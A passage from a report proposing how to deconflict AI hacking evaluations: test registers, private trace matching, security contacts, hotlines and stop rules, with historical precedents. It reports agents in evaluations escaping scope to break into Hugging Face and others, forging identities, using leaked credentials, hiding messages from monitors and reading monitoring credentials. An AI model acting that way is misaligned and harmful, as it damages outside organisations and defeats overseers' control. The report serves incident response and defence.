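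The closest proposal to such a register is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and others drafted in August 2026. According to The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, much as aviation staff report to NASA. The announcement does not mention a list of tests in progress. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, also favour shared incident reporting, and compare it to competing aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data. However, an incident can only be reported after someone has noticed it.

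Individual labs already hold much of the information a register would need. OpenAI, for example, keeps an internal evaluation index. On 20 July, it removed ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the Hugging Face attack, from that index.

### What an entry would contain

An entry should be short enough for software to fill in.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Example Lab | Shows who is responsible for the test |
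| Evaluator | Example Testing Ltd | Shows who may hold the network logs |
| Model class | Unreleased, strong at hacking, reduced safeguards | Tells defenders what they may be facing |
| Start and end | 13 July 06:00 to 15 July 06:00 UTC | Narrows the search |
| Egress addresses | Two network addresses and their hostname | Identifies direct traffic |
| Outside accounts in use | One account on a code-hosting site | Identifies activity that reaches a platform by another route |
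| Stop contact | A phone number that someone answers at night | Lets an outsider end the run |

The program that starts an evaluation should create its register entry and block any run that doesn't have one. If staff had to fill in a form, they would forget it when they were in a hurry, and forms are seldom completed in time for a quick restart like OpenAI's on 7 July. OpenAI can already block launches centrally, as it did with ExploitGym after the attack.

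At first, the accounts field can list only the accounts that staff gave the agents. AISI's agents created false identities, and OpenAI's agents used accounts whose passwords they had found online. A lab should therefore add any other accounts it finds in its logs, even after the run has ended.

How useful the register is, and how dangerous, depends on who can read it.

| Access | Main advantage | Main drawback |
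|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone can look up an address at 3 a.m. without asking for help | Attackers and competitors can read every entry |
| Members only | Labs can notice that they share an evaluator or a faulty environment | Most affected organisations will not be members |
| Query only | An outsider who submits a trace learns whether it matches, and nothing about other tests | Somebody has to run the service and guard it against misuse |

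The register would work best if its entries could be queried but not browsed, and if the list of participating organisations were public. A members-only register would have been useless to Sinan Can Demir, the student who caught AISI's agent, because he did not belong to any organisation that would have joined.

### Why a list of tests is not enough

If a complete public register had existed in July 2026 and Hugging Face had consulted it on 13 July, the company would have learned that OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark, perhaps along with several other labs. No entry would have named Hugging Face as a target, because nobody had planned to attack it. Looking up the attacker's address would not have helped either, because the attack came from a hijacked program at the cloud company Modal.

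The benchmark's name is worth adding to the entry because it might have helped Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier quotes, the agents read five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. An investigator who noticed this early could have phoned every lab running either benchmark. But this clue exists only when an agent is trying to steal the answers, and Anthropic's models attacked companies unrelated to the test's content.

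A register would also include any mistakes that labs make about their own tests. Anthropic believed its models had no internet access, so its entries would have shown no egress addresses. A company that looked up an intruder's address would have found nothing and might have ruled out a test.

An affected organisation can therefore use a list of tests mainly to learn whom to ask. To find out whose test it was, somebody has to compare the traces with the labs' logs of what their agents did.

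### Matching traces with logs

A matching system would work like a shared white cell. The affected organisation would submit its indicators once, and every member would search its own logs for them.

Hugging Face could have submitted its indicators on the evening of 13 July, a few hours after the agents' last recorded action. It has not published when it found each trace, so the example assumes it already had the ones below. OpenAI has since published enough detail to show what a search would probably have found.

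| Indicator | In OpenAI's logs | In another lab's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname of OpenAI's package service | Its own machine | Nothing |
| Two stolen Hugging Face credentials | Probably on the agents' message board, where they had posted such credentials on 11 July | Nothing |
| Account at Organization 1, another company | Uploads from 18:59 UTC on 9 July | Probably nothing, though its password was in a public archive |
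| The hijacked program at Modal | Commands from 08:30 UTC on 9 July | Possibly innocent traffic |
| Public datasets that the agents used to pass commands | Agents writing to them and reading them | Possibly ordinary downloads |

Another lab might have matched the Modal program, because it was a public service for checking CyberGym answers and any lab using the benchmark could have had a good reason to contact it. OpenAI would have matched all five indicators, including its own hostname, and the times would also have agreed.

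If OpenAI's search had taken six hours, Hugging Face would have known the source early on 14 July, about three days after the agents first got in instead of nine. OpenAI would have gained even more, because it would have had five days to secure its own network before agents read its cloud secrets on 19 July.

The search might have failed if OpenAI had looked in the wrong place. From 8 July the agents wrote their messages into folder names on the package service, so a search of file contents alone would have missed them. They also encrypted and split up many of their commands, and Hugging Face needed an AI model to decipher most of them. One agent had a website take a picture of a page containing stolen data, then read the text from the image. A program that looks for an exact string finds none of these disguised copies. It is more likely to find a credential in the agent's transcript, because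 the agent has to decode the credential to use it.

### Keeping the logs

None of this works if the lab has deleted its records. The SAFE draft would have members preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials from incidents, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Those records cover nearly everything needed for a match, but matching also requires logs of runs that nobody suspects yet, so the duty to preserve records would have to start before an incident.

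Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August. If it had deleted its logs after 90 days, it could have searched in good faith and found nothing. Labs should probably keep records of hacking evaluations for at least a year, and longer if they can.

The most useful part, an index of outside connections, costs little to store. If each of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review had made 10,000 outside connections and each connection took 100 bytes to record, the index would take up about 141 gigabytes, which fits on one cheap drive. Transcripts take more room, but a lab can compress them and store them on slower equipment.

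The index also has to connect each request with a run. Many of OpenAI's research programs shared one credential for the package service, so the account name in that service's records could not have shown which agent made a request. A separate credential for each run would let a lab trace a match to one transcript.

Labs should store the index where agents cannot read or change it. On 19 July, agents read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, and an agent with those credentials may be able to interfere with what the tool records. Passwords can also be stolen from the logs, so the index should hold only a fingerprint of each credential, which is enough for matching.

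Staff can also destroy evidence while repairing a system. When OpenAI took its package service offline on 5 July, it preserved the storage before bringing a rebuilt version online. If it had wiped the machine, it would have lost the records of what its agents had sent through the service.

### Comparing traces without revealing them

Affected organisations may not want to hand over their traces. Hugging Face used its own machines to analyse the attack, and said one benefit was that no credentials left its environment. Labs have a similar worry, since a list of every address their agents contacted would reveal a lot about their tests.

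The obvious solution is to exchange *hashes*. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length fingerprint, and nobody can calculate the text from the fingerprint. Two organisations that hold the same credential will get the same fingerprint, so they can recognise a match without sending the credential.

Hashing protects long random credentials but not network addresses. An IPv4 address, the common kind of internet address, has 2³² possible values, or about 4.3 billion. One graphics card can compute over a billion hashes a second, so anyone who receives a hashed address can try every possibility in less than five seconds. A credential made of 32 random hexadecimal characters has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. Account names and hostnames fall in between, because people choose them from guessable words.

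Anyone who already has a credential can still recognise its hash. OpenAI's agents had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, and anyone with a copy of that dataset could work out which of those credentials Hugging Face was asking about. That does little harm if Hugging Face has already replaced them.

For addresses and names, the two sides can use *private set intersection*, a method for finding out which items are on both of their lists without revealing the others. In one common version, it would work like this:

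1. Hugging Face and the lab each choose a secret number. Both turn every trace into a number by the same public rule.
2. Hugging Face scrambles its numbers with its secret and sends them to the lab.
3. The lab scrambles them again with its own secret and returns them in the same order. It also scrambles its own list once, shuffles it and sends it.
4. Hugging Face scrambles the lab's list with its own secret.
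5. Both lists have now gone through both secrets. Hugging Face looks for numbers that appear in both, and these are the shared traces.

The method works because the order of scrambling does not affect the result. Scrambling means raising a number to a secret power and keeping the remainder after division by a large prime *p*. If a trace becomes the number *h*, and the secret powers are *a* and *b*, then (*hᵃ*)*ᵇ* and (*hᵇ*)*ᵃ* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*.

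As a toy example, suppose *p* = 23, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, and both sides hold a trace that becomes 2. Hugging Face computes 2³ = 8, and the lab turns 8 into 16, the remainder when 8⁵ is divided by 23. The lab turns its own copy into 9, the remainder of 2⁵, and Hugging Face turns 9 into 16 as well, so the traces match. If the lab also has a trace that becomes 3, that trace ends up as 12 and has no match. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the secrets.

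Hugging Face can no longer work out the addresses on the lab's list by trying all 4.3 billion, because it would need the lab's secret to scramble each guess. It could still cheat by submitting every address as a query, so the lab should limit each query to perhaps 1,000 traces. The lab learns only how many traces Hugging Face submitted. If there is a match, Hugging Face can phone the lab and disclose the matching traces.

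Private set intersection relies on participants to be honest. A lab can leave embarrassing entries off its list, and the result will look like an ordinary failure to match. The two sides also have to write their traces in the same form, because capitalising one letter in a hostname produces a different number.

A first version of the system could work without private set intersection. Members could exchange hashes of credentials from the start, and a neutral office could compare the addresses and names. That technique would become worthwhile once companies began withholding queries because they did not trust the office.

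### False matches from shared addresses

Cloud companies reassign network addresses from one customer to another, and several customers sometimes share one. A lab's agent and an unrelated criminal may therefore have used the same address in the same week.

Suppose, for illustration, that a cloud company has two million shared addresses, and each lab's agents contacted 20,000 of them last week, or 1%. A company that a criminal has broken into submits ten of these addresses to 20 labs, none of which was involved. Each of the 200 comparisons has a 1% chance of a false match, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

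| What counts as a match | Chance that at least one of the 20 labs matches falsely |
|---|---|
| One shared address | 87% |
| Two shared addresses at the same lab | 8% |
| One shared address, contacted in the same hour | 1% |

The last row assumes that a lab contacted each address during only one of the week's 168 hours. Contact times are worth submitting along with addresses.

Real figures could be worse, because agents do not choose addresses at random. Nearly every lab's agents contact the large code-hosting sites, so an address belonging to one of those sites would match nearly every lab. The matching service should ignore such addresses and ask for an account name instead. A long random credential almost never matches by chance, but two labs' agents can find the same leaked one, as happened with the GitHub token that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up in July.

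### How other fields give advance notice

Armed forces and cloud companies have long registered tests that others might mistake for attacks.

| Arrangement | Minimum notice | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet agreement on missile launches, 1988 | 24 hours | Every launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile |
| US-Soviet agreement on strategic exercises, in force from 1990 | 14 days | One major exercise with heavy bombers each year |
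| Vienna Document, among European and North American states | 42 days | Exercises above certain sizes, such as 9,000 troops |
| Cloud companies' approval forms | Varies | Some simulated attacks by customers |

The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* requires little detail in the 1988 notices. Each side gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. For a submarine launch, the notifying side need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, and it may make the impact area as large as it likes. This protects the submarine's position, but the other side still knows not to treat the launch as an attack. A lab can similarly give a model's class and leave out its name.

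An earlier agreement, from 1971, covered only launches that went beyond national territory towards the other country. A 1972 agreement required the two countries to warn ships and aircraft away from an area, but not to mention that the danger was a missile. A register that listed only "network testing" would similarly omit that the test involved an AI agent.

The 1988 agreement is still in use. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries have lasted, whereas broader and more intrusive ones have often failed. The United States and Russia never opened a planned joint centre for exchanging launch data, because they disagreed about missile defence and did not trust each other. A register that required transcripts from every lab from the start might well fail too.

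Notice of exercises is more limited. Under the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), each side announces one exercise a year. The Vienna Document makes an exception for exercises that surprise the troops themselves, allowing a government to wait until they begin to announce them. AI labs would need a similar exception because an evaluator may have only two or three days to test a model, but the labs' software can register a run the moment it starts.

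The cloud companies' forms are the closest match to an AI register. Amazon's cloud business, for instance, asks customers to describe certain simulated attacks beforehand, including the dates, the accounts and machines involved, and a phone number. If a machine on the form starts behaving like an attacker, Amazon knows whom to call before shutting it down. The form would not have exposed the hijacked program at Modal, because its owner was not running a test.

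### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

A correct notice is useless if it doesn't reach the people watching for attacks. On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo about three research rockets that scientists would launch from the island of Andøya. The letter gave the launch period (15 January to 10 February), the hours of the day and the areas where each stage would fall. The ministry ended the letter by telling the embassies that no reply was necessary.

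One of the rockets was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage rocket for studying the northern lights. The scientists had launched 607 rockets since 1962, but this one was much larger, about the size of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched nuclear missile, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018). The 1988 agreement did not apply because this was a Norwegian research rocket.

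When the rocket took off on 25 January 1995, the crew of the Russian radar station at Olenegorsk had not heard about it. They saw what looked like a ballistic missile rising off Norway. A general in the warning service later explained that a civilian rocket and a nuclear missile look practically the same early in flight. The officers had no time to ask their superiors for advice, so they followed their instructions and reported a possible attack to Moscow.

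Within minutes President Boris Yeltsin had the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff received theirs too, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). One commander reportedly mistook the falling rocket stages for more warheads. The leaders tracked the rocket until its last stage fell into the sea. Russia's warning satellites probably also helped, because they showed no launches from the United States.

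How close this came to war is uncertain. Both accounts describe Russia's nuclear forces as on high alert, but the former CIA director James Woolsey testified in 1996 that it had been "not a full strategic alert". Yeltsin told the press the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time.

Nobody has established why the notice failed. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History thinks a bureaucratic error is the most likely cause, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the reasons are unknown. A clerk may also have registered the letter properly without anyone noticing that this rocket was different. After some 600 harmless launches, another letter from Norway would not have attracted much attention.

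Each explanation suggests a different remedy for AI tests. If the letter got lost, the ministry should have asked the radar command to reply, and a register should likewise confirm that its notices arrive. If somebody filed the letter without reading it closely, the ministry should have put the rocket's size in the first line. Defenders would also soon stop reading notices if they received one for every routine evaluation. A query service largely avoids both problems, because defenders ask when they get an alert. The radar crew had only minutes and could hardly have used such a service, but a company dealing with an intruder usually has hours.

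### Secrets, attackers, absent members and old entries

Labs will object that a register could leak their plans. OpenAI had never meant to release the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and a competitor would have liked to know about it. Even anonymous entries could reveal how fast a lab was testing new models. Alberque and colleagues report that China has resisted a launch agreement with the United States over similar concerns about operational security and intelligence gathering. Query-only access and vague model classes address most of these concerns, because a competitor who doesn't hold a trace from a test learns nothing about it.

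The danger from attackers is more serious. Criminals could use a list of egress addresses to find models that are good at hacking and have reduced safeguards, and to learn when defenders expect strange traffic. Even with a query-only register, a criminal could submit addresses until one was confirmed as a test, then try to take over that machine and attack from it. The service should check who is asking, limit the number of queries and keep a record of them. It should also have the lab call the organisation back on a number the lab has looked up itself, so that an anonymous caller never receives confirmation of a test.

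The register will miss tests by organisations that don't join. The Hague Code of Conduct, an international scheme for announcing missile and space launches, has 145 member states, but China, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined. Members may also leave if others contribute less. Russia once stopped its voluntary launch announcements and complained that the United States and other nations were not announcing theirs, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*.

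The register should answer queries even from organisations that register no tests of their own, because limiting answers to participants would shut out the companies that need help. A better way to encourage registration would be for cloud companies to require it of customers who run hacking evaluations, just as they already ask for notice of some simulated attacks. The register should also accept one-off entries from organisations that have not joined. Missile testing offers a precedent. China notified several countries, including the United States, before it tested a long-range missile over the Pacific in 2024, although it has not joined the Hague Code and has no launch agreement with Washington.

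Old entries cause trouble because addresses get reassigned. The 1988 agreement deals with old notices by making each one valid for four days from the planned launch date. The notifying side need not report a cancellation or a delay within that time. An AI register could let each entry expire at the planned end of the run unless the lab's software renews it.

An expired entry should stay searchable, since an organisation may find traces of a test months later, and accounts or files can outlast the run that created them. But it should no longer be used to explain new activity. If an address appears in an entry that expired last week, the defender should treat today's traffic from that address as an attack and ask the lab about both the entry and the traffic.

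## Contact points, hotlines and coordinating centres

A company that has found a lab's name in a label or a register still has to reach someone at the lab who can stop the test. Labs also need a way to reach other organisations whose systems they find in their logs. Anthropic had identified three affected organisations by 24 July 2026, and six days later it still could not reach one of the three.

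Every extra person who has to forward a message adds a delay and may lose it. Suppose an outsider's email goes to a lab's help desk, then to customer support, the security team, the evaluation team and finally the engineer on call. If each of the five handles 90% of these messages correctly, the engineer acts on 59% of them (0.9⁵). If the outsider can instead phone a security desk that pages the engineer directly, the engineer acts on 81% (0.9²).

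### Where to look for a contact

An investigator who knows the organisation's web address can look for contact details in security.txt, a small text file at a fixed place on the website. *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Foudil and Shafranovich, defines the format, which the IETF published as RFC 9116 in 2022. The file must give an expiry date, preferably less than a year away, and at least one contact, which can be an email address, a phone number or a web page. Optional fields cover encryption, preferred languages and the organisation's policy on reports.

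The format is meant for reporting weaknesses in products and websites. Foudil and Shafranovich advise against relying on it during a break-in, because an intruder who controls the website can replace the contact with their own. If a lab's agent has just broken into a company, the lab should therefore compare the company's file with an older copy before using it to send a warning, or check its own transcripts to see whether the agent changed the file. The risk is lower for a company looking for a lab's number, since the lab's public website is probably intact.

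A lab can adapt the file without waiting for a new standard. Any line that starts with a hash sign is a comment, so the lab could add one that reads "Suspected activity from our AI tests: call the first number, day or night".

If there is no such file, the investigator can guess an address. Crocker (1997), in *Mailbox Names for Common Services, Roles and Functions*, lists standard addresses, including security@ for security queries, noc@ for network faults and abuse@ for "inappropriate public behaviour". Crocker puts abuse@ under customer relations, so a report that a lab's agent is attacking someone could reach customer relations staff instead of security staff. A lab should send mail for both abuse@ and security@ to the same on-call desk. Crocker also recommends an automatic acknowledgement, and a lab's should include the emergency number because an automatic reply doesn't show that anyone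 has read the message.

Often the investigator has only a network address. Five regional registries record who holds each block of addresses, and most let anyone look up a contact. According to *WHEREIS* (2026), 99% of blocks in the North American registry have at least one contact with an email address, compared with 41% of IPv4 blocks in the European registry and fewer than 30% of blocks in the African registry. The European figure may be too low, because that registry also keeps contacts in its members' own records.

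Walder and Schmidt (2023) reported that the European registry, RIPE NCC, tests about 2,000 of its abuse contacts a week, enough to cover each one once a year, and that 6% to 8% fail. According to a message on a RIPE mailing list, most holders of failed contacts had technical faults or had registered the personal mailbox of someone who later left, and weren't trying to avoid complaints. A contact should therefore belong to a post, such as "duty security officer", rather than to a person.

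A registry lookup can also lead to the wrong party. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a hijacked program, and a lookup would have led to the cloud company, not to the customer who owned the program. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 24 hosting providers and web agencies in eleven countries about reports of compromised customer systems. Most said they handled such reports routinely and would remove malware or phishing pages. But they considered the weakness that had let the attacker in to be the customer's problem, and they had little reason to look further when hosting was cheap and break-ins happened many times a day. A victim can therefore expect a host to stop an attack but not to find out who started it, and should ask the host to keep its logs and forward the message to the customer.

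### How many organisations can be reached

The share of organisations that publish a security contact varies widely. In 2020, *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* found no security contact for 62% of the vulnerable domains it identified. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (Neef, Schlunke and Hennig, 2025) found that half of the 40 companies in Germany's main share index had a security.txt file or a programme for receiving reports in spring 2023, and that 37 did by January 2025.

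Chile is much further behind. In *The Coverage Gap*, Mellafe (2026) checked 915 operators that the government has designated as vital, including power companies, hospitals and banks. Only 16 (1.7%) had a valid security.txt file, and none of the country's four major banks did.

The two counts aren't quite comparable because Mellafe's includes only security.txt, but 35 of the German companies had that file too. New EU security rules may account for part of the German rise. One company told Neef and colleagues that it mainly aimed to comply with those rules and had put up the file while still working on the rest of its programme. A lab whose agent hits a large European company will probably find a contact within minutes, but a small firm, or a large one elsewhere, may have none.

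Guessing a security team's address is a poor substitute for finding a published one. When Neef and colleagues found no published security contact, they wrote to security@ at the company's domain, and 12 of those 26 emails bounced. Security teams completed four questionnaires, all from the ten addresses the researchers had looked up by hand.

### How many recipients act on a message

For a decade, security researchers have warned strangers about weaknesses in their systems and measured what happens. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviews their results, some of which appear below.

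| Year of study | Recipients | Channel | Share that fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Network operators with the widely publicised Heartbleed flaw | Email | 57% |
| 2016 | Network operators | Email | Up to 18% |
| 2019 | An internet provider's customers | Email from the provider | 75% |
| 2019 | An internet provider's customers | Restricted connection until they acted | 87% |
| 2021 | Website owners | Email | 34% |
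| 2021 | Website owners | Letter | 76% |
| 2024 | Operators of systems behind connected devices | Email | 2% |

Even the low figures may overstate the effect of email, because some recipients would have fixed the problem anyway. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) describes 111,951 emails sent in May 2023 about errors in a setting that protects domains against forged mail. Two weeks later, 3.3% of all the errors found were gone. But the researchers hadn't emailed anyone about the most common kind of error, and their totals imply that it still fell by 2.9% in the same two weeks, compared with 3.6% for the rest, so the emails may have achieved very little. They also caused little annoyance, drawing about 300 thank-you messages and three complaints.

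In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024), recipients opened about four in five vulnerability notices, helped by contact addresses from files that advertising companies maintain for their own business. Only 14% of those who opened one replied. A lab that emails a company and hears nothing can't tell whether the company has fixed everything or never saw the message.

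A notice about an escaped agent should do better than these campaigns because it reports a break-in that has already happened, not a weakness that somebody might exploit. It also usually goes to only a few organisations, so the lab can phone each of them. Letters worked well in the 2021 study, which suggests that a message stands out when the sender has obviously taken some trouble. A letter is too slow for a first warning, but if nobody answers the phone, a courier can deliver one the next day.

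If many people have accounts on one platform, it is better to contact the platform than each person. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes notifying operators indirectly about a flaw in the internet's naming system. Only 54% of the vulnerable servers were fixed, but 98% of the affected domains became safe, so the fixed servers must have handled most of the traffic-directing records at risk. AISI needed only one contact, at GitHub, to notify several users its agents had dealt with.

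Interviewees in *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) had learned to watch their abuse mailboxes at weekends and over Christmas, and one advised against starting a scan on a weekend. AI labs could follow the same advice. The break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's own alert both fell on weekends. Starting an evaluation on a Tuesday morning gives everyone several working days to notice a problem.

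### Asking a coordinating centre to pass it on

A company that finds a suspicious trace and doesn't know whom to ask can contact a computer security incident response team (a CERT or CSIRT). National teams accept reports from organisations they don't know and have contacts at many others. In the US, the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, works with companies through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) describes how the agency handles companies' reports about AI systems.

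Suppose that a maker of hospital software finds an intruder whose speed suggests an AI agent. The company suspects a test but doesn't know whose, and it doesn't want its customers to hear about the break-in. A centre that worked along CISA's lines would handle the report like this:

1. The company reports the addresses, file fingerprints and times it has recorded. CISA's checklist also asks whether the reporter obtained the information directly, and how confident it is.
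2. The centre checks the report for errors and compares it with others. If two more companies have reported the same address, it now has three victims of one agent.
3. It looks for the owner of each address and account, using registries and its own contacts.
4. It removes the company's name and anything else that would identify it, then sends the traces to the labs and evaluators that might recognise them.
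5. If a lab answers that the agent was its own, the centre asks whether the company wants to speak to the lab directly or stay anonymous.

At the fourth step, the centre has to tell each recipient how far they may pass the message on. Most centres use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The labels have no legal force, and anyone who wants to share a message more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender. They were not designed for AI tests, where another company often holds the logs. If the label bars the recipient from forwarding a query to that company, the query may go unanswered.

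| Label | Who may see the message | Effect on a deconfliction query |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people who receive it | The duty officer can't show it to the colleague who searches the logs |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The lab can search its own logs but can't ask its evaluator |
| TLP:AMBER | Also the organisation's clients who need it | An evaluator can ask the labs it works for, but a lab can't ask its evaluator |
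| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's professional community | All labs and evaluators in the community can search |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The sender might as well publish it |

For most queries, TLP:AMBER with the added sentence "You may share this with your evaluators" would work best. Under plain TLP:AMBER, OpenAI would have needed the sender's permission before forwarding a query to Irregular in July.

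The checklist in CISA's playbook covers the attacker's identity in some detail but has no question about whether the activity might be a test. The playbook also excludes "AI safety topics", by which CISA means risks to life, health, property or the environment. An escaped agent that breaks into a company is a cybersecurity incident, so the playbook should cover the break-in, but a duty officer who hears the word "test" could easily mistake it for an AI safety topic and refer the caller elsewhere.

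A centre also needs a plan for when a lab doesn't reply. CERT/CC, a coordinating centre at Carnegie Mellon University, usually publishes a software flaw 45 days after it first contacts the maker, whether or not there is a fix. That deadline pressures the maker, but 45 days is far too long to wait during a break-in. RIPE NCC's procedure for unresponsive contacts is a better model. According to Walder and Schmidt, its staff email and phone every contact they have, then approach the company that supplies the member's internet connection. A member that doesn't respond for a long time can lose its membership. For an AI test, the centre would similarly try the lab's security desk, then its management, then the cloud company that hosts the test and can switch it off.

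How much a centre helps depends on the number of recipients. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos report that researchers who wanted to warn thousands of operators found national centres ineffective because the task was too large for them. But when a flaw affects software makers, a centre may know of many that the finder has missed. One research team knew of at least six makers of Wi-Fi equipment affected by the flaw it had found, and after it involved CERT/CC, that number rose to 84. An escaped AI test is more like the Wi-Fi case because it involves a limited number of labs, evaluators and victims.

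A centre still adds a step, and *Don't Get Hijacked* cites an earlier comparison in which direct notices led to more repairs than notices sent through CERTs. A company that already knows which lab to call should call it and inform the centre at the same time.

The US centres are also less dependable than they were. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and CERT/CC relies largely on federal money. The legal protection promised in the playbook to companies that share traces comes from a 2015 law that keeps the information out of public-records requests and regulatory enforcement. Congress let that law lapse on 1 October 2025 and revived it six weeks later, at first only until the end of January 2026. A company that plans to rely on a centre should phone it once beforehand, preferably at night, and have its lawyers check which protections apply.

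*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposed a US government coordinator for AI. It would receive reports that a model had a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and pass them to agencies that could prepare for it. The coordinator could also relay deconfliction queries, since it would already have contacts at the labs and in government. But it would need staff on duty at night to handle these queries, which reports about a model's abilities rarely require.

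### What makes a hotline work

Organisations that expect they will need to contact each other can set up a direct line in advance. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took up to twelve hours to deliver and translate. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August.

The link carried text between teleprinters, although films usually show it as a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language and translated what it received. This gave both leaders time to think and an exact record of what the other had written.

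The main cable of the Washington–Moscow hotline ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link as backup. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, day and night, often using literary passages with no political meaning. When a Finnish farmer ploughed through the cable, a missed test could alert them to the break before they needed the line in a crisis.

The hotline was first put to serious use during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, and one of the messages was a deconfliction notice. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft to help it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were on their way and why. Without that message, Soviet ships in the area that saw American warplanes heading towards the fighting might have concluded that the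 US was joining in.

US and Soviet ships followed each other closely, sometimes collided, and aimed real guns at each other in simulated attacks. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and required commanders to use agreed signals. The agreement drew on the International Code of Signals, which has a two-flag signal meaning that a ship is carrying out exercises and others should keep clear. A commander could read it without an interpreter or a call to headquarters.

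If something went wrong anyway, the navies exchanged information about it through their naval attachés, the officers stationed at their embassies. When an attaché left, a successor took over the job, so the channel survived changes of staff. Delegations from the two navies also met every year to review the incidents, even during most of the crises of the 1980s. They mostly kept the discussion between naval officers and out of public view, which made it easier to admit a mistake.

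A hotline between labs could copy most of this at little cost. Each member would need a phone number and an encrypted text channel, both assigned to a post with someone on duty at all hours. Members would send addresses and account names by text, because people easily mishear them over the phone, and call to make sure someone is awake. Once a year they would review every query and how long the answer took.

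Regular testing of the contact points is the easiest part to neglect. Suppose that 7% of contacts break each year, roughly the failure rate in RIPE NCC's checks. With one test a year, a broken contact goes unnoticed for six months on average, so about 3.5% of contacts are broken at any time. With weekly tests, the share falls below 0.1%. Some tests should take place on a Sunday night, and the person on duty should have to reply, since an automatic acknowledgement would only test the equipment.

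### What the labs already share

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six companies in the information-sharing pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have built a legal framework that lets competitors share this information without breaking antitrust law. A hotline would need such a framework too.

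The agreement covers flaws in AI models, attacks on them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A notice that a lab's own model had attacked somebody would therefore have to count as information about a dangerous capability. The agreement was not designed for emergencies. Members may use what they learn to improve their plans for future incidents, but the brief describes no hotline, duty roster or list of emergency contacts. The Frontier Model Forum also told a workshop at NIST in May 2026 that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting.

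The pilot also lacks evaluators and affected companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both belonged to it in July 2026, yet OpenAI heard about the faulty test environment from Irregular, not Anthropic. Staff at the labs may have each other's private numbers, which would help them but not Hugging Face, whose security team needed a number for a lab it had not yet identified.

The Forum could add a contact list without reopening the agreement. One page would be enough to list a role, a phone number and a text channel for each lab and the evaluators it uses. National CSIRTs and the large code-hosting platforms should have a copy, because victims are most likely to contact them. For everyone else, the Forum could publish a single number and forward the calls.

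### From the duty desk to the stop button

Once a message reaches the lab, the person on duty needs the authority to stop a run and a rule for when to use it. OpenAI published such a rule in August 2026 as part of its response to the Hugging Face attack. AI monitors check what its models write and do, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the people paged can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

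This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the test to continue. In July, OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours after its alert. If the rule had been in force and the alert had paged staff immediately, they would have had about half an hour to respond. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

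The new rule should define a false alarm as an alert in which the agent stayed within its permitted scope. Without that definition, the on-call staff who let the scanning evaluation continue in June could have called the alert a false alarm even under the new rule, because they knew which test had caused it.

The person who receives an alert may be asleep. OpenAI is working on a system that automatically ends an evaluation if nobody responds within a short time. It is also building a tool to stop all runs of a particular evaluation or type of agent at once. This tool would have helped in July, when hundreds of agents were taking part and stopping one would have achieved little.

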